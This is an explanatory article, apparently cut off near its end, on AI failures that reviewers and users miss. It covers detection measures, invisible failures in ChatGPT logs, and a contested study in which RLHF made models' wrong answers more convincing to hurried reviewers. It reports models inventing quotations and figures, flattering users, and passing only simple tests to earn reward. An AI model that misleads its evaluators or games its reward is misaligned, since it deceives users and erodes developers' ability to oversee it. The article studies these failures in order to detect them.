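# Detecting AI failures that developers and users do not notice

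## What makes a failure go unnoticed

An unnoticed failure is wrong, unsuitable or unintended behaviour by an AI model that the people who review or use its outputs do not recognise as a failure. Most of these models are language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write stories or produce computer code. Some failures are obvious, such as an answer that breaks off halfway or a refusal of a harmless request. Others go unnoticed because they look like good work, as when a confident answer cites a source that does not exist and the user has no reason to look it up.

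Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, use a narrower term, invisible failure, for cases where something went wrong in a conversation but "the user gave no overt indication that there was a problem". Their definition depends on the user's reaction, which a researcher can look for in a transcript. If a user spots the mistake and closes the window without comment, the failure counts as invisible even though the user noticed it. Failures can also go unnoticed outside conversations, as when a paid reviewer approves a faulty program before release.

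### Four causes

The people who check an output often have too little time or know too little about its subject. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes far longer to read.

Some mistakes are noticeable only to readers from a particular place. *JuICE* (2026), a study by researchers at KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, gives the example of a story set in Bangladesh in which a character sits in a coffee shop. A local reader would expect a roadside tea stall instead.

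A failure can also go unnoticed when each output is acceptable on its own and the fault lies in how often something recurs. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began regularly mentioning goblins in their metaphors. One "little goblin" did no harm, so a reviewer who read answers one at a time had no reason to object.

A failure can also go unnoticed because nobody looked at the kind of case in which it occurs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's release process had no test that measured this tendency.

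One failure can have several of these causes at once, but each cause needs a different remedy. Extra time helps a hurried reviewer, but a reader who knows nothing about Bangladesh can study the story all afternoon and still not notice that the coffee shop is out of place. Even an expert can't recognize a pattern from a single answer, so someone has to count how often it appears across many answers.

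### How developers review outputs

The form of review that takes the least effort is a test set, a fixed collection of prompts, most of which have a reference answer that is treated as correct in scoring. A computer can mark thousands of mathematics answers, or run thousands of programs against prepared tests, without anyone reading them. The score covers only the kinds of prompt that somebody thought to collect, and errors in the reference answers make it less accurate.

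Stories and advice have no single correct answer, so developers pay people to grade individual answers or pick the better of two. Human grading is slow and costs money, so many researchers now use an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to grade a model's outputs. An LLM judge can grade far more text than any team of raters, but it can miss errors that take a human reader to catch, such as cultural errors.

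OpenAI described further checks in its May 2025 account. Expert testers on its staff use each new model before release to get an impression of how it behaves, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a release, but at that time they focused on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, though mostly to track progress. It then runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers and their usage with those for the old version.

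User ratings are plentiful, but they reflect only what users notice and choose to report. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to press the thumbs-down button and may well press thumbs-up. Potts and Sudhof's category of invisible failures includes conversations that end cleanly with the user believing false information. A monitoring system that searches for complaints cannot distinguish these conversations from successful ones.

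### From review to training

Review results help developers decide whether to release a model, and developers also use them to train it. In OpenAI's account, the usual training process starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a broad set of ideal answers, written by people or existing models, so that it learns to produce similar ones. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals turn each answer into a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal may represent correctness, safety or what users like. When the scores come from people's ratings, or from a model of their judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

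Wen and colleagues explain how errors arise by separating three easily confused quantities. True correctness, R*, is the verdict experts would reach without a time limit, and it is too expensive to collect for every answer. Human ratings, R^human, come from individuals under time pressure, who rely on shortcuts and tend to approve answers that are assertive, wordy or flattering. Training mostly uses R^train, a cheap automatic substitute for human ratings that inherits the raters' weaknesses. It is typically a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer.

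Suppose raters compare a correct but hesitant answer to a hard question with a wrong answer that supports itself with an invented quotation. If they choose the wrong answer often enough, the reward model learns to score invented quotations highly, and reinforcement learning makes the model produce more of them. Training can therefore make a model habitually produce the kind of error that raters miss, even if nobody intends it.

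The programming part of the experiment by Wen and colleagues is a small-scale example of this. In a pilot study, their evaluators tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program. The researchers therefore gave the model full reward whenever a program passed the two simplest of the prepared tests, which averaged 34 per problem, even if it failed all the others. This crude reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

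The training records can look normal while this happens. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the independent researcher Bajaj uses the title phrase for any state in which a system is failing but every measurement in use gives the value of a healthy system. One of Bajaj's examples is a flawed reward, which rises as it would in a good training run because the model is getting better at earning it. Failures can also enter through supervised fine-tuning. Developers reuse their own models' answers as training examples, so an unnoticed habit in one version can enter the training data for the next, as OpenAI found with the goblins.

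### How to measure what reviewers miss

To say how well a reviewer works, one needs outputs whose correctness is already known. Let *a* be the number of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, *b* the number of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, *c* the number of correct outputs that the reviewer flags and *d* the number of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts. Five measures follow:

- Detection rate, *a* / (*a* + *b*): the share of truly wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. Other names for it are recall and sensitivity.
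- False approval rate, *b* / (*a* + *b*): the share of truly wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts as right. It equals one minus the detection rate.
- False alarm rate, *c* / (*c* + *d*): the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong.
- Precision, *a* / (*a* + *c*): the share of flagged outputs that are truly wrong.
- F1, 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate): a kind of average (the harmonic mean) that comes out low if either of its two ingredients is low.

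The detection rate means little without precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, because a reviewer who flags everything scores 100% on detection. Papers also use different names for these measures. Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the false approval rate in this report, because they treat approving an answer as the positive result.

*JuICE* tested whether LLM judges could find the passages in long answers that native speakers had confirmed as cultural or linguistic errors. The best judge, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a precision of 0.4646 and a detection rate of 0.5535, so its F1 was 2 × 0.4646 × 0.5535 / (0.4646 + 0.5535), or about 0.505. Fewer than half of its flags matched a confirmed error, and it missed about 45% of the confirmed errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher precision (0.55) but found only 36% of the errors, and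 its F1 was lower at 0.44. The precision figures are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers kept an error only if all the human validators agreed on it. A flag that convinced one native speaker but not the other counted against the judge.

Detection rates matter most when a developer compares two versions of a model. Suppose that two versions each give 1,000 answers to the same questions and, for simplicity, that reviewers raise no false alarms.

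| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in 1,000 | 120 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 60% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 48 | 60 |
| Errors that go unnoticed | 72 | 40 |
| Reported error rate | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| True error rate | 12.0% | 10.0% |

A model that makes more errors can have a lower reported error rate if reviewers miss more of them. For example, if version A makes 120 errors per thousand answers and reviewers catch 40% of them, they report 48. If version B makes 100 and reviewers catch 60%, they report 60. A developer who trusts the reported rates will release A, which leaves 72 unnoticed errors per thousand answers instead of B's 40. Without false alarms, the reported error rate is the true error rate multiplied by the detection rate. Because A makes 1.2 times as many errors as B, A looks better whenever reviewers catch B's errors at more than 1.2 times the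 rate for A's, which here means above 48%. Dividing each reported rate by its detection rate would rank the versions correctly, but an ordinary review does not measure the detection rate.

Wen and colleagues measured a gap of more than twenty points between the detection rates for two versions of the same model, one before RLHF and one after. On questions that both versions got wrong, evaluators' false approval rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of the reward models in the study, so the detection rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. The three-minute limit and the kind of question were the same for both versions.

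### Beat the Machine

Machine-learning researchers encountered this problem in simpler systems well before ChatGPT. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes classifiers, programs that in this case sorted web pages by whether they contained hate speech or adult content. Advertisers wanted to keep their advertisements off those pages. The classifiers also gave a confidence score for each decision. The paper divides their errors into two kinds, using terms borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. Known unknowns are cases where the classifier has low confidence, so its builders know to check them. Unknown unknowns are cases where it is confident and wrong.

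*Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) describes a classifier that did excellently in tests and then failed with high confidence on pages unlike any in its training data. Its builders did not notice the problem during testing because the test pages came from the same collection as the training pages and had the same gaps. In a later interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis called this the assumption of a "closed world", in which the available data represent the whole world.

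Checking random pages is an inefficient way to find important errors when they are rare. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right 95% of the time on each class (they write "95% error rate", but their arithmetic only works for 95% accuracy). Less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, so about 20 of 20,000 random pages contain it, and the classifier passes one of those as harmless. To find that one page, people have to inspect all 20,000, including about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged. People often inspect the pages about which the classifier is least certain instead. This finds errors faster, but they are "known unknowns", meaning errors in cases where the classifier's confidence was already low.

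So the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to search the web for pages that the classifier would get wrong. People the researchers trusted then checked each page the workers found. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong.

In the first design, workers waited minutes or hours for a verdict and could not tell whether they were playing well. When the researchers added an instant display of the classifier's decision, workers looked for easy errors, where the classifier mistook harmless pages for hate speech. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the task in two, one part for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless and one for harmless pages that it flagged as offensive. They also tied the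 bonus to the classifier's confidence, so that workers earned the full 50 cents only for errors it had made with near certainty.

For comparison, student interns inspected a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. They found errors in 16% of the adult-content cases and 9% of the hate-speech cases, while paid workers found errors in more than 25% and 27% of the pages they submitted. The workers' rates measure how productive the search was, not the classifier's overall error rate, because workers submitted pages they expected to fool it. More tellingly, in a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had passed an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the interns' sample were near misses.

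The errors the workers found also had regularities. When Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on those errors alone, it could tell the two kinds of error apart with fairly high accuracy. It did poorly on the interns' errors, and a model trained on the interns' errors did poorly on the workers', so the two methods had found errors in different areas. Fixing the errors proved harder than finding them. According to Ipeirotis, the team could not add the new cases to the existing classifier without making it perform worse.

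## ChatGPT users who did not react to failures

Attenberg and colleagues paid people to look for errors. People who use ChatGPT have their own work to finish, and when they get a bad answer, they may not say so or may not notice. The failure is still in the conversation log, but no developer can have people read millions of conversations, so Potts and Sudhof used language models to read conversations instead.

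Their conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT and in return agreed to have their conversations published without their names. The answers came from OpenAI's models of that period, such as GPT-4. For the first version of the study, from March 2026, the researchers used 196,704 conversations in English. For the revised version, they used a sample of 100,000 and changed how they annotated them.

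### How the models read the conversations

In the revised method, models first go through a conversation turn by turn (a turn is one user message and the answer to it) and tag events such as a factual error, a contradiction or a complaint from the user. A model then uses only the report of these tags, not the conversation, to judge whether something failed and whether the user reacted. A failure counts as visible if the user overtly objects to it, and a conversation with both visible and invisible failures counts as mixed.

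Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, applied the same procedure to a sample that runs to July 2025 and named the models they used. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each tagged every conversation separately, and Opus 4.6 made the final classification. The models also developed the tagging instructions over several rounds, with guidance from the two researchers.

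Because of the split, anyone who doubts a classification can look up the tags behind it. But the classifying model can't check the conversation, so if the taggers report a factual error where there was none, it has only their reports to rely on.

The annotators found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. Of these, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. The two versions of the study report similar shares of invisible failures but very different overall failure rates.

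| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations analysed | 168,563 | 100,000 |
| Share with a failure | 18% | 63% |
| Invisible share of failures | 78% | 79% |
| Invisible share in conversations of more than one turn | 55% | 50% |

Both samples come from the same dataset, so the failure rate probably more than tripled because the definition of failure changed, not because ChatGPT's answers did. In the first version, a conversation failed only if the annotator decided that the answer had missed the user's goal. The revised method counts any sign of failure anywhere in the conversation, including much smaller faults. The 63% is therefore not the share of users who got nothing useful. In the first version, the annotator rated 84% of the conversations good or acceptable, and "acceptable" included one where the user asked for a 50-word summary and got 100 words.

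### Confident errors, mismatched answers and users who leave

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several. In the type they call the confidence trap, the model gives wrong information without any sign of doubt and the user accepts it. In one example, a user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019. ChatGPT named Baltimore, citing the FBI, and said the city had 348 homicides. The user then asked about Chicago, and ChatGPT gave 492. When the user asked again which city had the most homicides, ChatGPT switched to Chicago without mentioning its earlier answer. The annotator tagged a missed goal, false confidence and a contradiction, and the failure was invisible because the user never objected. However, the user may well have asked about Chicago because they doubted the first answer.

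A silent mismatch is a competent answer to a different question from the one the user had in mind. One case from the first version comes close, although the researchers present it as an example of a broader problem, a model writing before it has asked what the user needs. A teacher wanted 75-word directions for whoever would lead the first meeting of a school's professional learning community, a group of teachers who study their own practice. ChatGPT did not ask about the grade level, the subject or the group's purpose. It produced a generic list (welcome the members, do an icebreaker, agree on guidelines) that ran over the limit. Nothing in the list is false, and a reviewer who did not know the school would probably approve it.

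A third type, the walkaway, covers users who leave without getting what they wanted and without saying so. For example, someone asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up the overdue invoices, gets one that adds up all the invoices, and closes the window. The log looks the same as that of a user who left because the formula worked. The annotator has to infer the failure from the quality of the last answer, and Potts and Sudhof call this the hardest type to identify. In the first version, walkaways accounted for 5.9% of failures, but the tag used to count them also covered conversations that broke off in the middle of an answer, which may have had a technical cause.

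The most common type of invisible failure in the first version was drift, where the answer moves away from the request, often by adding material that nobody asked for. The confidence trap was second. Third was what the researchers call the mystery failure, where the annotator decided that the user's goal had not been met but attached no other tag to explain why. The researchers treat these cases as gaps in their list of tags, but some could equally be mistakes by the annotator, which would explain why it found no specific problem to tag.

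### Which failures users point out

Among the ten largest domains, only software development clearly had more visible failures than expected. The first version calculates the expected rate by assuming that type and domain are unrelated. Potts and Sudhof plausibly suggest that failures are more visible in software development because programmers can run the code, many of them are experts, and they are used to telling the model what went wrong. Creative writing and interface design had more drift than expected. Mystery failures were concentrated in creative writing, content production and lifestyle questions, where it is harder to say what a correct answer would be. The researchers warn that their measure exaggerates small differences, and the same patterns were weaker in plain percentages.

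A low rate of visible failures in a domain may therefore mean that the answers are good or that users cannot judge them.

The user's skill also seems to affect whether a failure is visible. In the follow-up, a model rated users in 26,958 conversations on their fluency with AI, meaning how well they work with it. Among the least fluent users, 86% of failures were invisible, compared with 22% among the most fluent. The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent, partly because they brought harder tasks.

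This result is partly circular. The rating model rated users' fluency only from the transcript, using behaviour such as refining a request over several turns or, as a sign of low fluency, passively accepting answers. A user who disputes a wrong answer therefore earns a higher fluency rating and makes the failure visible in the same message. Potts and Sudhof found that fluency still predicted visibility after controlling for conversation length and task difficulty, but this check does not remove the overlap between the two labels. Separating them would require measuring users' skill outside the conversation, for example with a test beforehand.

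### The effect of one-turn conversations

In 63% of the 100,000 conversations, the user wrote one message, got one answer and stopped. A failure in such a conversation is invisible almost by definition, because the user sent no later message that could show a reaction. Counting only longer conversations lowered the invisible share of failures to 50%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 79% comes from one-turn conversations. Of the 62,557 failed conversations, 49,368 were invisible and 13,189 were visible or mixed. This estimate assumes that all 13,189 had more than one turn, since users can only react to a failure in a later message. If half of the failures in longer conversations were invisible, then about 13,189 invisible failures also came from longer conversations, or fewer if some of the visible or mixed failures had only one turn. That leaves at least 36,179 from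 one-turn conversations, which is 73% of all invisible failures and about 58 of the 79 percentage points. By Potts and Sudhof's own numbers, then, one-turn conversations account for most of the invisible failures, although they deny this.

The 50% figure probably underestimates how often users in general stay silent after a failure. It comes from longer conversations, which include nearly all the users who complained, because objecting to the first answer creates a second turn. Those conversations leave out many users who did not complain, because a user who gives up after the first answer leaves only a one-turn conversation. The 79% figure is limited in a different way, because nobody can tell from a log that ends after one answer whether the user was misled, annoyed or content with a flawed answer that was good enough.

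### Whether the annotators are right

All of these results assume that the annotators' labels are correct. Potts and Sudhof measured how far models agree with one another. Agreement shows that the labels aren't one model's quirk, but the labels could still be wrong, because models that learned from similar text can share a mistake or a gap in knowledge, as LLM judges do with cultural errors. The models also did not fully agree. For the first version, the researchers had two other models annotate 2,000 conversations, and one of them, GPT-5.2, put far more failures in the mystery category. They concluded that GPT-5.2 was worse at the task. They may be right, but they had no reference answers to check this against.

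People checked only a small part of the labels. During the first version, the researchers tuned the annotator against 60 conversations they had reviewed by hand, and then each read 100 more alongside the model's analysis. A reader who has just seen a list of faults is likely to find them. The researchers report that the model often caught problems they would have overlooked, and that properly checking one conversation could take extensive research because users asked about everything from broken code to pop culture.

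Human labels would not necessarily have settled the question. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of an OpenAI study of ChatGPT usage, the study's human annotators hardly agreed on the quality of 149 WildChat conversations. Their agreement score was 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't agree on whether a conversation went well, a model's rating of it needs more support than a second model's rating.

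Annotator mistakes also affect the 79%. If the annotators wrongly mark a good answer as a failure, the user will normally not have complained about it, so the false alarm is counted as an invisible failure and raises the share. If 30% of the 62,557 failures were false alarms of this kind, removing them would leave 30,601 invisible failures out of 43,790, or 70%. Missed failures lower the share, because a failure is easier to overlook when no user complains about it. The claim that most of the recorded failures drew no reaction is therefore fairly robust, but the number of failures depends directly on how strict and accurate the annotators are.

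The makeup of the sample of 100,000 conversations adds some uncertainty, because variants of a single prompt could account for thousands of them. The prompt went viral in 2023 and had ChatGPT write instructions for Midjourney, an image generator. The results often did not match what the user had specified. In the follow-up, 4,335 of the 26,958 conversations used variants of this prompt, and the main analyses exclude them. These conversations are probably also in the sample of 100,000, since the follow-up took its conversations up to October 2023 from that sample.

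Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, and Bigspin AI's *llms.txt* (2026) describes the company's product as "detecting conversation failures that standard monitoring misses". The company therefore benefits if the share of invisible failures is high. This doesn't show that the numbers are wrong, and the researchers have published their code and data, but the most useful next step would be a check by people who have no financial interest in the result.

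### The replay with newer models

GPT-4 is long out of date in 2026, so a developer may reasonably question whether the findings still apply. Potts and Sudhof addressed this differently in the two versions of their study. For the first, they had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether the causes of failure in a sample of 1,044 failed conversations would persist in a much more capable model. It answered "definitely" for 4% and "probably" for 90%, so the first version estimated that 94% of such failures would persist. The reasoning was that most failures came from how the model behaved, such as answering when it should have asked what the user meant, and only 7% came mainly from a lack of ability.

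For the revised version, they gave 2,000 of the prompts to newer models and had the annotators look for failures in the new answers. The failure rate on these prompts fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The 41.7% applies only to this subset; the rate for the full sample was 63%. If 94% of the failures had persisted, the subset's rate would have stayed at about 39%, so the 94% was badly wrong as a forecast of how often newer models would fail.

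One of the first version's examples suggests why. A user asked whether a new employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave. ChatGPT replied that the employee generally would be and, in the annotator's judgement, left out a minimum period of employment. Opus 4.6 predicted that a better model might know the rule but still present it too confidently, without advising the user to consult a professional. A user who gets the right rule in a confident tone has not been misinformed, so the overconfidence may persist while most of the harm disappears. The question put to Opus 4.6 did not separate the persistence of the overconfidence from the persistence of the harm.

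The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The lead annotator was also one of the models under test, so it graded its own answers. A model that gets a fact wrong when writing is likely to accept the same error when grading. Potts and Sudhof also trusted the annotators on the old conversations because they were far more capable than GPT-4, but a new model has no such advantage when it grades another new model. Even if the annotators caught every failure in the old answers and only half of those in the new ones, the true rate for the new models would be just under 20%, less than half the old rate.

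Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this finding deserves less weight than the drop in the failure rate. It rests on fewer than 200 failures per model, and nobody knows whether the people who wrote the prompts in 2023 and 2024 would have objected to the new answers, because they never saw them.

A low failure rate can still produce many failures. In the first version, the researchers calculated that a 1% failure rate would mean 26 million failures a day, based on ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic of about 2.6 billion messages a day. This calculation applies a rate for whole conversations to single messages, so it is at best a rough guide to the scale.

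### What a developer can learn from complaints

Complaint rates can mislead in the same way as the reported error rates of versions A and B, because some users react to a much larger share of failures than others do. In Potts and Sudhof's follow-up, the least fluent users had a failure in 24% of their conversations and reacted in about 14% of those, or about 3.5% of all their conversations. The most fluent users had a failure in 64% and reacted in 78% of those, or about 50% of all their conversations. Failures were 2.7 times as common among the most fluent users, but overt reactions were 14 times as common. A developer who compared two products by their complaints might conclude that the one for experts was many times worse, when much of the difference came from who used each one.

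Complaints are more useful when the users and their tasks stay the same. A sudden rise after an update is a good reason to investigate, and someone can read the conversation behind each complaint. A fall is harder to interpret, since the new version may make fewer mistakes or its mistakes may be more convincing. In software development, complaints probably cover a larger share of failures because users find out quickly whether the code works.

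Thumbs-down counts have the same limits, and they also don't show what was wrong with an answer. They can show which kinds of use people like. The OpenAI usage study separates "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice, from "Doing" messages, which request a product such as a text or a program. In a passage quoted by National Review, OpenAI's researchers report that Asking messages got consistently better ratings, both from a classifier that estimates satisfaction and from direct user feedback. This is sound evidence that users were more satisfied with those answers, but much weaker evidence that the answers were more often correct, because people usually ask for information they do not have, while someone who asked for a program can see it crash. The difference between satisfaction and correctness matters even more when a developer uses ratings as a reward signal, since training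 then favours whatever pleases the user.

In most conversations users do not react, so a developer needs another source of information, and only model annotators are cheap enough to read a whole log. Their labels are best used to decide which conversations people should read. Experts could then judge a random sample of the flagged conversations, without seeing the labels, to estimate how many of the flags are right. Judging a second random sample, from the conversations that the annotators did not flag, would let the developer estimate how many failures they miss.

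## How often human reviewers approve wrong answers

Asking experts to judge a sample of conversations only works if they can recognise wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tested how well people do this with reading-comprehension answers and computer programs, where the researchers already knew which outputs were correct. People judged outputs from the same model before and after RLHF, because the researchers suspected that training for human approval makes errors more convincing.

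### The experiment with answers and programs

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The researchers gave each person ten practice answers, then dismissed those who made too many mistakes or agreed blindly with the model, which left 35. For the programming task, they recruited 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students, and kept ten after a similar trial.

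Reviewers in the reading task saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes, although an average passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Reviewers in the programming task had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Neither group knew which outputs came from the model after RLHF.

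The researchers trained the reading model, a small version of Meta's Llama 2, separately with two reward models. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers rewarded the programming model, a small version of Deepseek-Coder, for passing the two simplest prepared tests.

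| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approvals, right or wrong (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| False approval rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approval rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in false approvals (points) | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
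| Mistaken verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

In all three cases, people approved more outputs after RLHF, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The increases in false approvals given in the paper's abstract, 24.1% and 18.3%, are in percentage points. The relative increases were about 60%.

Before RLHF, the reading reviewers were wrong on 41% to 43% of outputs, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than guessing and were wrong on 58.5% of outputs.

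Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Reading reviewers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and tried slightly more tests on them. The increase in mistakes was also widespread, since nine of the ten programmers and more than 70% of the reading reviewers made more mistakes after RLHF. The false approval rates rest on only about 100 questions per experiment, because the researchers counted only questions that both versions got wrong. With a sample that small, chance could easily move a single rate by up to ten points, but it is unlikely to produce rises of 18 to 24 points.

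Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for truly correct outputs. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the original reward caused most of the increase in false approvals, and that RLHF with a better reward would cause a smaller increase.

### Two outputs that deceived reviewers

One reading question was whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but the model chose the alien race both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it supported this answer with a line in which a character insists that everybody is happy. The reviewer noticed that the line didn't rule out robots. After RLHF, the model argued that the Belphins come from another solar system and quoted lines about the stars. The reviewer was satisfied that this argument "provides the evidence needed".

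The new quotation fits the wrong answer better, but it doesn't rule out the right one, because robots can come from another solar system too. To catch the mistake, the reviewer had to find the part of the story that shows what the Belphins are, and nothing in the model's argument indicated where that was. Checking that the quoted words appear in the story would not have helped.

Reviewers missed errors in programs for a different reason. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the prepared tests and the one written after RLHF passed only 26.8%, yet the reviewer approved the later one. The earlier program had a separate, clearly named function for its central check, so the reviewer could find the mistake there. The later program put everything in nested loops and if-statements. The reviewer couldn't follow the logic, so they tried some test inputs, and the program passed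 them all.

This is the expected result of a reward for passing simple tests. The programs written after RLHF also had fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as code that reads past the end of a list.

An automatic detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity did no better than the reviewers. It had identified almost perfectly the bad outputs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it was hardly better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that became convincing by accident.

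### Faults in the training setup

Wen and colleagues described their training as a "standard RLHF pipeline", implying that their result would apply to ordinary development. After inspecting the code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the setup was far from standard.

The most serious fault is that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage. They scored each answer using only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. A reader of the original paper could hardly have known this, because its list of training inputs omits the passage for both the reward model and the language model, even though the language model did see some of it.

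The code showed the language model only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to settle the question. A model without that information can only guess and then defend its guess. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This would explain why accuracy stayed near 50%.

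They then corrected one of the three experiments, reading with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't take in passages that long, and had the model reason before answering. With the original setup, they had reproduced the pattern in which the reward rises and accuracy slips, but with the corrected setup, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward.

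Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing passages, but another of their runs contradicts this. When they brought back the shortened stories and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages explain why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the new model or the new instructions must be part of the reason accuracy stopped falling. They didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

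The criticism of the programming result is weaker. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have led the model to write dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model, so they do not show that the 18.3-point rise would shrink in a better setup.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because real reviewers also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since a person with three minutes for a passage that takes 15 to read hasn't read most of it either, and will also reward an argument for how it sounds. But it doesn't do much to justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer, because a developer who wanted correct answers would supply it. Chandna and colleagues also object that Wen's paper never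 mentions these choices, so readers assumed the setup was normal.

This criticism doesn't undermine the measurements of the reviewers, which show how people judged the outputs they were given, however the model had learned to write them. Even before RLHF, people approved 41% to 47% of the wrong reading answers and 30% of the wrong programs. The experiment also shows that training against a reward that cannot check facts can make wrong answers more convincing. It can't show how large this effect is in commercial RLHF, where the model and the reward model normally have the text they need.

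The re-examination doesn't settle that either, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human review. Their corrected model is right more often, but the 28% of answers it still gets wrong might be just as convincing. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

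### Time limits and fluent writing

Every reading reviewer had three minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how many more errors people would catch in ten or thirty. It does suggest what hurried reviewers use as clues. In another reading question, about open-access journals, the model invented figures for the gains to the British and American economies. The reviewer agreed with it and wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Unlike in the Belphins case, searching the passage for the figures would have shown within seconds that the model had invented them.

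Fluent writing can also mislead people who are not under time pressure. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several unnamed chatbots in three rounds. The evaluators often confused criteria meant to be separate, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser and checking took more work, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible.

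Each round changed both the tasks and the evaluation forms, and the evaluators may have been tired by the later rounds, so it is hard to say which of these was responsible. Still, the confusion of criteria matters for anyone who uses rating forms, because a high mark for correctness may add little information to a high mark for clarity.

### Planted errors

Most developers don't have reference answers for everything their reviewers judge, but they can still estimate how often reviewers miss errors by planting some. Someone inserts errors into some of the outputs, records where they are, and counts how many the reviewers find. The false alarm rate is the share of unaltered outputs known to be sound that reviewers object to.

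In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used this method to test whether experts notice an LLM judge's mistakes. Their judge, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten criteria without help. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could change their own scores. The researchers warned them that the judge could be wrong, but did not tell them that some of its scores had been altered.

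The 26 valid planted errors were false scores attached to unaltered videos. Each false score differed from the judge's original by at least two points; 9 were higher and 17 were lower.

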